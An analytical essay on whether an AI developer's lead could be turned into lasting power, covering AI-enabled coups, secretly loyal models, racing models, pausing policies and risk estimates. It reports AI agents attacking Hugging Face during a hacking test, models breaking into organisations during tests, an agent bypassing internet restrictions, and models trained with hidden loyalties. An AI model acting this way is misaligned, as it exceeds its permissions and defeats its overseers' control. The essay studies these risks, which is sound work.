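Executives would also have to trust their own AI. Davidson's interviewer, Daniel Filan, argued that someone who can train a model to hide its loyalty should worry that the model is hiding a different loyalty from them. Davidson wasn't persuaded that this would deter a company that had already tested the model and decided to sell it. But he agreed that companies worried about losing control of their AI would be slower to put it into the army, which would make a company coup harder.

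Rivals and open models could also end exclusive access before anyone used it. Forethought accepted that groups with less money could often reproduce frontier abilities one to two years later. In 2026, followers were faster. Open-weight models were about half a year behind, and OpenAI seems to have matched the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview within weeks. At that pace, exclusive access doesn't last long enough for most political plans.

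Forethought's report argues that automated research could make a lead of months far more valuable. That may be right, but the argument then depends on an intelligence explosion, which is uncertain. Competitors who catch up also protect against a takeover only if they share their models with people who can resist it. But when hacking skill spreads, it reaches people who want to attack a government as well as those defending it. The report therefore recommends giving dangerous abilities to several trusted groups that watch each other, rather than to a single group or to everyone.

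Finally, armed forces take years to build. The hypothetical drone programme in the previous section took 25 months even with AI speeding up every stage, and a secret programme would also need a site, materials and suppliers who didn't ask what it was for. This is a good reason to doubt that a company a few months ahead could build its own army. The reason is weaker once the state has automated its forces, because the plotters would then only need to take control of existing weapons. They might do this by hacking, or through political authority over the people who install the software.

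Together, the objections are strongest against a company acting alone in the near future and weakest against a head of state whose army already relies on AI. Such a leader may not need a lead to take power.

### The debate after Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, giving people a real case to debate. *The coup that arrived early*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's decisions defensible but the opposite of the open oversight that Forethought had recommended. Its main criticism is that Forethought's report gives no clear way to tell a responsible restricted release from a dangerous concentration of access.

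"Inverse" is too strong, because for hacking, Forethought's report recommends giving new abilities first to the people who secure critical systems, which is roughly what Anthropic did. Anthropic's partners included Google, a direct competitor with the expertise to judge the model. But the criticism that a dividing line is missing is fair, because both kinds of release begin with a company choosing a few users, and both can be justified on grounds of safety.

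The recommendations in Forethought's report suggest that a restricted release is less worrying if the users are independent of the developer and include auditors and legislators from more than one party. It also helps if several users can see how the developer's own executives use the model, and if the developer can't withdraw access from a critic. Anthropic's programme did well on the number of independent users but less well on who chose them, since a private company decided which organisations could prepare for a new kind of attack and which had to wait.

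The case is weak evidence about whether outsiders would notice a plot. According to *The coup that arrived early*, the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary called an emergency meeting within days of Anthropic's announcement. Officials reacted quickly because Anthropic had told everyone what the model could do, which someone planning to seize power would have kept secret.

### How a brief advantage could become permanent

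A group's AI lead has to last only until the group controls something that opponents with better models can't easily take back, such as the army. If opponents obtain an equally good model six months after the group takes control of the army, they still don't command its robots or have the legal authority to replace the robots' software.

This makes the timing of a lead as important as its length. Suppose a president's office has four months of exclusive access to much better AI. If the army is still mostly human, the office would have to win over many officers in that time, and most would probably refuse. If AI already runs much of the army and the government is about to decide whose orders that AI must follow, the office only has to get that decision made in its favor.

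Davidson argued on AXRP that when a government automates its army, somebody unavoidably determines in advance what the army will do in a constitutional crisis, whether or not they think about it. Requiring the machines to obey the law is the obvious safeguard, but Filan pointed out that it could be too rigid. The United States, for example, began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson agreed that machines that strictly follow today's law might prevent some changes that most people would later welcome.

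A leading developer could also use a short advantage to remove rivals. Forethought's report mentions buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging their training runs. It adds that a government merger of AI projects could create a lead of many years. Some of these steps are legal and could happen long before anyone attempted a coup, so each might look like ordinary business or national security policy. Hadshar stressed to Qureshi that power could become concentrated gradually, not only through a deliberate seizure.

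Keeping power requires more than an obedient army. Davidson recalls that soldiers who took power in a coup in Ghana eventually handed it back to a more democratic government, because dissatisfaction was widespread and the country couldn't function without other people's cooperation. A ruler with enough AI could replace the workers and officials who refused, and later even the allies who had helped with the coup. Replacing them would take far more automation than seizing power, so a ruler who automated the army but still needed human doctors, engineers and farmers could face the same trouble as the soldiers in Ghana.

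A new dictator would still have to deal with other countries. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the best strategy for taking over the world might be to take the United States first and then use its economy, army and lead in AI. A dictator could remove one obstacle to economic dominance by stopping American companies from competing to sell AI cheaply abroad. But if China had equally good AI and its own nuclear weapons, controlling the United States would not bring control of China, and the dictator's power abroad could be limited even if it were permanent at home.

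The main defence against a coup that Davidson and his interviewer Rob Wiblin identified is that many people who now hold some power would lose it. Generals, legislators, judges, company boards and even most senior members of a ruling party therefore have a selfish reason to ask whom a new AI system will obey. They need to ask before the system replaces the people they rely on, because afterwards they may be unable to enforce their objections.

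## Is a larger lead safer or more dangerous?

A leader that is well ahead can pause to test its systems without losing first place. It can also do more with those systems before anyone can stop it. People who disagree about whether a large lead is good for the world mostly weigh these two effects differently.

### Time to be careful

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a leader can use up part of its lead, either by pausing for some months or by moving much of its compute from improving its models to making sure it can control them. He doesn't think a treaty could replace a lead, because a state that secretly broke it might gain a decisive advantage within months. He contrasts this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of weapons each, so neither could gain much by cheating. If both had given up all their weapons,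 the first to rebuild a few would have had an enormous advantage.

The value of a month of delay depends on when it comes. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time couldn't deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn from their failures. By September 2026 they could, and Amodei thought that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a lead is most useful to a developer that still has it when its models become dangerous.

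### Power without a check

Katzke and Futerman reply that AI powerful enough to dominate other countries would also give the people who controlled it unprecedented power at home. A race makes this worse, because the project has to move quickly and in secret, without public debate. They also doubt that winning by a wide margin would be safe, because superintelligence could give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and such fast growth is when a developer is most likely to lose control of it.

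Forethought's note on world government adds that the board of the first project to build AGI would by default have the final say over what the project's AI systems do. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the board could choose to give power back to everyone else, but nobody could force it to.

The two sides are partly talking about different measures of a lead. Those who think a larger lead is safer focus on the months it gives the leader to be careful, while those who think it is more dangerous focus on the gap in capability, which gives the leader power. If progress speeds up, a six-month lead becomes a wider gap in capability but allows no extra time for testing, so it is more dangerous and no safer. Slowing every developer down narrows the gap while leaving the same six months for testing. In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, a lead both improves safety and concentrates power,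 because OpenBrain has time to replace a treacherous model and a small committee ends up in charge.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how cautious a leading AI developer can be and still win the race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

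Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, the expected value of the outcome to the second team is s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e. So the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more, and still win.

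With maximum enmity and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces it to 40 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also studied races in which teams know only their own capability, or not even that. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated with their formulas. The inputs are illustrative, so the percentages aren't forecasts.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
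|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams. It is also safer when their capabilities vary more widely, because a team then gains relatively little by cutting precautions. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how they compare, because a team that knows it has a close rival has a reason to take risks. Real developers are nearest to the last column, since they can see from public benchmarks roughly how close their rivals are.

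In the model, the effect of a lead depends on how it compares with the time a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. Suppose that gain is six months, the length of pause that Aschenbrenner thought might be necessary. With maximum enmity, a two-month lead then allows a safety level of only one-third, and a six-month lead allows complete safety. A longer lead adds to the leader's power without making its AI any safer. A two-year lead, for example, gives the leader another 18 months in which nobody can match its AI.

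The model can't show how dangerous that extra power is, because it leaves out abuse by the winner. A team that built a perfectly obedient AI and used it to rule the world would count as a success. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which makes sense if the only danger is an accident. But a merger also removes a rival that could have resisted a coup by the leader.

The leader in the model also uses its whole lead to be cautious, because caution has no downside for it until the second team can overtake. A real company loses revenue while it waits, and its managers may not believe the danger is real.

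### Pausing only when ahead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect in February, applies similar reasoning. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy included a commitment to pause development. The new policy makes the duty to delay depend on competitors. It defines a "highly capable" model, roughly, as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one, it will delay as long as it needs to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has "a significant lead".

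Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. It also promises to match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in the racing model. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, someone who pushed for the change inside Anthropic accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the condition about a lead but adds that the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

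The commitment doesn't specify how many months make a lead significant. In September 2026, OpenAI's best public model was level with Anthropic's, so Anthropic could hardly have claimed a significant lead over its nearest rival.

### Did the pauses of 2026 change who led?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026 anyway. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions.

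None of these pauses visibly changed who led. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest run, and listed GPT-6.2 Astra less than eight weeks after the September announcement. After Amodei's September essay, Alberto still thought OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the frontier, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Two weeks of progress adds about half an ECI point, so a pause that short wouldn't be visible in the scores even if it had delayed OpenAI by the full two weeks.

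Anthropic announced a longer delay, of at least six weeks, on 30 November. It had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks of progress at the usual pace is about 1.6 ECI points.

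Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claims that the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic's six-week delay can't explain the claimed ranking, because the delay affects a model that Anthropic hadn't begun to train. Any harm to Anthropic's position would appear only in 2027. The delay is still some evidence that a company will pause briefly without a clear lead, though it is far shorter than the pause Aschenbrenner had in mind.

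Anthropic may already have lost more of its lead by keeping Claude Mythos from the public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that holding the model back from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But delaying a release differs from delaying training, because the company's own staff can still use the model.

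According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk thought that AI research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from public release. Withholding them would give society more time to prepare for misuse, but it would also widen the insiders' lead over everyone else.

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company can more easily persuade others to copy its safety practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the extra influence doesn't justify the acceleration because, he says, Anthropic's practices are still inadequate and a company in second place can also set an example.

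### Slowing down together

If all American frontier developers slowed down together, none would have to fall behind another, and the gaps in capability between them would grow more slowly. They could also use the country's lead. If two American companies are level and every Chinese developer is six months behind, neither company can stop for long on its own, but both can use those six months if they stop together.

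If American developers slowed down, their lead over China would shrink unless China slowed down too. Amodei says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a delay of a year or two could erase it. In Gan's illustrative example, a follower six months behind with less compute needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped. Even at that pace, delaying for two years without losing the lead would require China's agreement or much tighter limits on Chinese developers.

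Amodei also wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exemption for safety work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short and wants development to stop. He assumes self-improving AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the delay Amodei asked for in September. These are upper limits on the delay, because older models could continue the research during each wait.

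The main obstacle to a joint slowdown is that the US and Chinese governments don't want one. Alberto reports that Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Freedom Bunker reports a different objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He argues that officials with the power to stop AI development would need controlling too, and that established companies could write the rules to keep competitors out. A fixed waiting period leaves officials less discretion than a licence to train would, but Amodei's version lets an agency extend the wait.

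### Putting evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work inside a company narrow the gap between what it knows and what governments and the public know, but they don't directly change its lead over its rivals. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR in October, and by the end of November METR had reported that AI was helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Public benchmarks can't measure that speedup.

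Evaluators could also confirm that a pause is real. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic is the only source for the original date of its next training run and for the delay. The company mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, but only someone inside could check the details. Better evidence about rivals' precautions would also help Anthropic apply its promise to match them.

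The main objection is that evaluators may see too little and have no power to act on what they find. Mowshowitz reports that companies haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Another risk, based on the racing model, is that companies might take fewer precautions if they learned from evaluators' reports exactly how close their rivals were. The reports should therefore reveal more about safety practices than about unreleased abilities.

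### Sharing the best models

Sharing access shortens the leader's lead over whoever receives it. If legislators, courts and competing companies could use the best models, the leader would find it harder to take power at home. Sharing the benefits abroad could also reduce enmity, and in the racing model, halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead.

Forethought tentatively suggests that a coalition of democracies should run the first AGI project under a temporary agreement, with fixed voting shares so that no member could gain power by rapidly increasing its population. Other countries would receive large benefits and credible assurances about their independence. One reason Forethought prefers democracies is a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join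 such a project.

The usual objection to wider access is that it makes misuse, distillation and theft more likely, which reduces the time the lead was supposed to provide. Letting people use a model on the developer's computers is less risky than giving them its weights. But the developer can withdraw that access, perhaps when users most need it to resist the developer.

### Restricting exports

Export controls on chips lengthen the American lead over China without changing any American company's lead over another. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports these controls, along with stronger measures against theft and distillation, so that China doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei does.

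The main objection to export controls is that they make China less willing to cooperate. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". In the racing model, a 50% longer lead allows no more caution if enmity also rises by 50%. Export controls also don't require American companies to spend the extra months on safety, and without an agreement to slow down, those companies could use up the time competing with each other.

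## How much does the assumed lead change estimates of the risk?

A larger lead gives its holder more power, but an estimate of the risk also has to allow for how likely such a lead is. It combines three probabilities: that the leader has a lead of a given size once AI is powerful enough to matter, that it can convert that lead into lasting power, and that somebody does so. The calculation multiplies the three for each possible size of lead and adds the results:

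P = Σ P(lead) × P(leader can convert it, given that lead) × P(somebody does so, given that they can)

### A worked example

The probabilities in this table are invented. The totals are the chance that a leader could convert its lead into power, and they don't account for whether anyone would try.

| Lead | Chance the leader can convert it | Chance of this lead, forecast A | Product | Chance of this lead, forecast B | Product |
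|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 2% | 60% | 1.2% | 30% | 0.6% |
| 3 to 12 months | 10% | 30% | 3.0% | 40% | 4.0% |
| Over 12 months | 40% | 10% | 4.0% | 30% | 12.0% |
| Total | | 100% | 8.2% | 100% | 16.6% |

In forecast A, leads of more than a year are the least likely case but account for nearly half of the total risk. In forecast B, they are three times as likely, and the total risk doubles. If a leader that could take power did so half the time, the total would fall to 4.1 percent in forecast A and 8.3 percent in forecast B.

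The assumed lead matters this much only because the chance of conversion rises twentyfold from the shortest leads to the longest. If that chance were 8 percent for every lead, the total would be 8 percent in both forecasts. Nobody knows how steep the rise really is. In Sytsma's simulations for RAND, the chance of an extreme income gap rose much more gradually with a longer head start.

### Are current lags a guide to the rare case?

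In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were level on public models, and most other developers were six or seven months behind. These gaps are good evidence about the typical lead under present conditions, but weak evidence about whether the chance of a future lead of more than a year is 10 or 30 percent.

Part of the problem is that there are few observations. No company had a public lead of more than 12 months over its nearest rival in 2024, 2025 or the first nine months of 2026. If we treat these periods as three independent draws, we would see no long lead 73 percent of the time if the true chance were 10 percent a year, and 34 percent of the time if it were 30 percent. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower figure, and the draws aren't really independent, because the same few companies were competing throughout.

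The bigger problem is that conditions may change. The public record comes from years when people directed nearly all AI research. In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview transcript from Cognitive Revolution, Tom Davidson gives reasons to expect larger gaps later, including automated research, a government merger of AI projects, and rising costs. Spending on AI development was roughly tripling each year, and at that rate a $10 billion project would grow to $1 trillion in a little over four years. The world was producing less than $1 trillion of computer chips a year, so he thought only one or two companies could work on that scale.

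These arguments about the future could be wrong, but the short lags of 2026 offer little reassurance unless one rejects the arguments.

### Published estimates

Davidson gave his most specific estimate in the same interview, originally the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). He guessed that an AI-enabled coup in the United States had about a 10 percent chance over the next 30 years, though he would have said about 2 percent from existing political trends alone. On AXRP the following month, he again gave 10 percent, but without a deadline, and called the number "very made up". The two 10 percent estimates come from one person a few weeks apart, so their agreement doesn't make either more reliable.

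He also explained roughly how he reached his 10 percent estimate. He thought it fairly likely that very few companies would develop superintelligent AI, with weak checks on their executives, and that the government could take control of the technology if it tried. He was less sure that anybody would take a step as extreme as building a secret loyalty into the AI, or that the plan would then work. Giving each of these two uncertain steps a 40 percent chance yields 16 percent, which he treated as close enough to 10. He then wondered whether the estimate should be higher, because company executives and heads of state are separate routes to a coup. If each route had a 16 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one coup would be 29 percent.

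Davidson's two steps correspond to whether somebody tries and whether they can succeed. He didn't assign a probability to each size of lead, so readers can't directly update his 10 percent if leads turn out shorter or longer than he expected. He indicated that open models as good as the best closed ones would lower the risk without removing it, and he listed the gaps between leading companies, and between them and open models, among the warning signs. He declined to give a number for the next five years, but said he wouldn't see a risk on that timescale without an intelligence explosion. His short-term worry therefore depends much more on automated research than his 30-year estimate does.

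The problem profile by 80,000 Hours describes the probability of extreme power concentration as "high enough to be very concerning" but gives no number. It also cites two forecasts about conditions that could contribute, one from a survey of AI researchers and one from Metaculus, a forecasting website. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Wiblin in August 2025 that "doom" by 2100 was 70 to 80 percent likely. He meant that economic and political pressures would gradually take control away from people, even though AI systems obey their operators, and that much of what humanity values would then be destroyed.

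| Source | Event | Probability | Lead assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years | About 10% | No fixed lead, and some routes need none |
| Davidson | The same risk from political trends without AI | About 2% | None |
| 80,000 Hours | Extreme power concentration | No figure | No fixed lead, and a capability gap is one of several causes |
| Survey of AI researchers | Explosive progress two years after human-level AI | 20% (median) | None, since the question is about speed |
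| Metaculus forecasters | A G20 country fields a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030 | 30% | None |
| Duvenaud | Destruction of much of what humanity values by 2100 | 70–80% | None |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they refer to different events. Duvenaud's event includes futures in which no person holds power, while an autonomous weapon is at most one component of a coup. Explosive progress need not give anyone a lead if several companies share it. Kokotajlo's 2019 estimate of at least 30 percent, since withdrawn, was for a project becoming able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, whether or not it used that ability.

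Small changes in the question can also change the answer a great deal. The same survey's combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date moved to 2116 when the question was about every occupation becoming fully automated. Estimates of concentrated power are probably also sensitive to how the question is asked. In the forum post *New 80k problem profile*, the profile's author, Rose Hadshar, notes that some people worry mainly about one person or a small group taking control, while others include hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. Someone using the wider definition should give a higher probability even if they expect the same future.

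Readers of her post disagreed about how serious the risk is. One, who works for a grant-maker, thought it at least as great as the risk of AI itself taking over. Davidson had ranked it just behind AI takeover in importance, though he gave the two similar probabilities. Another was unusually optimistic, arguing that people soon run out of selfish uses for vast wealth and that even a few powerful people would then spend much of it on others. That is a reason to expect less harm from concentrated power, but not a reason to think it less likely.

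### When a large lead is also a long one

The worked example sorts leads by their length in months, but a leader also needs a large enough gap in capability. Longer leads tend to come with larger capability gaps because fast progress can increase both.

In the earlier extension of Gan's model, the follower was four months behind. If only the leader's research becomes four times as fast, the gap eventually grows sevenfold and the lag rises to seven months. Once the follower's research speeds up by the same factor, the lag returns to four months, but the gap stays wider than at the start. Fast progress therefore widens the gap in both cases, but lengthens the lag only while the leader gains more speed than its rivals. The 80,000 Hours profile similarly says that competitors may have intelligence explosions of their own, so the leader's advantage lasts only if they start far enough behind or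 its first boost is big enough.

Treating the gap and the lag as independent makes the risk look too small if explosive progress makes both more likely. Suppose taking power requires both a large gap and a long lag, and each has a 20 percent chance. If they were independent, the chance of both would be 4 percent. Now suppose explosive progress has a 20 percent chance (the survey's median, used here for illustration). If it happens, a large gap has a 70 percent chance and a long lag 60 percent. If it doesn't, those chances fall to 7.5 and 10 percent. Each still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance of both is now 9 percent.

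Explosive progress would also make short leads more dangerous, because the leader could get far ahead before its rivals automated their own research. Suppose that, in forecast A, leads under 3 months had a 20 percent chance of conversion during explosive progress and 2 percent otherwise. The total would rise from 8.2 to 10.4 percent, with the same lead lengths and the same 20 percent chance of explosive progress.

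This effect is limited because elections, procurement decisions and construction would still take months or years. A forecaster who looked only at the capability gap would miss cases in which the leader had far better AI but too little time to use it.

### Adding the routes that need no lead

A head of state whose army relies on loyal AI systems needs no lead to attempt a coup. In the Cognitive Revolution transcript, Davidson says that even a hundred competing AI companies wouldn't remove this risk.

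The loyal systems might not need to be a majority. Davidson told AXRP that 10 percent could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side, so plotters succeed by convincing everyone that they have already won. Very small groups have seized power without any technological advantage. According to 80,000 Hours, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Both countries had much weaker institutions than the United States, so these cases don't show how often such a small force would succeed in an established democracy.

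Power could also become concentrated without a coup, and an estimate of coup risk would leave that out. According to the profile, about half of world output, or roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI did most of that work and AI companies supplied most tax revenue, governments would have less reason to serve voters, however many companies were at the frontier. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described one possible result, in which elections continue and voters get richer, but a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

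In other cases a short lead matters only at the start. In a fictional scenario from the profile, a company called Apex AI automates its research in 2029 and rivals follow within months. The US government merges the country's AI projects under a nine-member council, and Apex uses its early lead to win three seats and supply the council's computer systems. By 2035 Apex and one other company can steer almost every important decision. Under the worked example, this would be a short lead with a 2 percent chance of conversion. That estimate may be too low if governments are likely to respond to a close race by merging projects.

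Economies of scale might concentrate power too. Large organisations are hard to run partly because people have different aims and need a lot of coordination. Copies of one AI system could share the same aims, so an organisation staffed by them might keep growing well past the size at which a human one becomes unwieldy. A commenter on Hadshar's post credited this argument to the writer Wei Dai and called it the most important one about economic dominance.

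Hadshar was unsure that copies of a single AI system would outperform many specialised ones. She thought a very large organisation of copies could lose creativity and suffer the same failure everywhere at once. She also doubted that economies of scale could concentrate power without a capability gap. If many countries had similar AI and all learned that letting one system run everything worked best, each could do so, and she saw no reason why one country would then dominate.

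Her reply is convincing about one country dominating others, but less so about power within each country. Even if two countries had equally good AI, economies of scale could leave each with one organisation running most of its economy. A handful of people in each country might then make nearly all the important decisions, although voters or millions of shareholders could control the organisation instead.

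Davidson said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that industries tend towards monopoly when, as in AI, products are very expensive to develop, cheap to supply to one more customer, and much like their rivals. A company might therefore capture the market without being far ahead technically. He doesn't claim that only one developer will remain, and there was still more than one in September 2026.

The more likely these routes are, the less the assumed lead changes the total risk. In the worked example with a leader that acts half the time, the risk was 4.1 percent in forecast A and 8.3 percent in forecast B. Adding an independent 5 percent chance that power becomes concentrated without a lead raises the totals to 8.9 and 12.9 percent, so forecast B is about 45 percent higher than forecast A instead of twice as high. If that chance is 20 percent, the totals are 23 and 27 percent.
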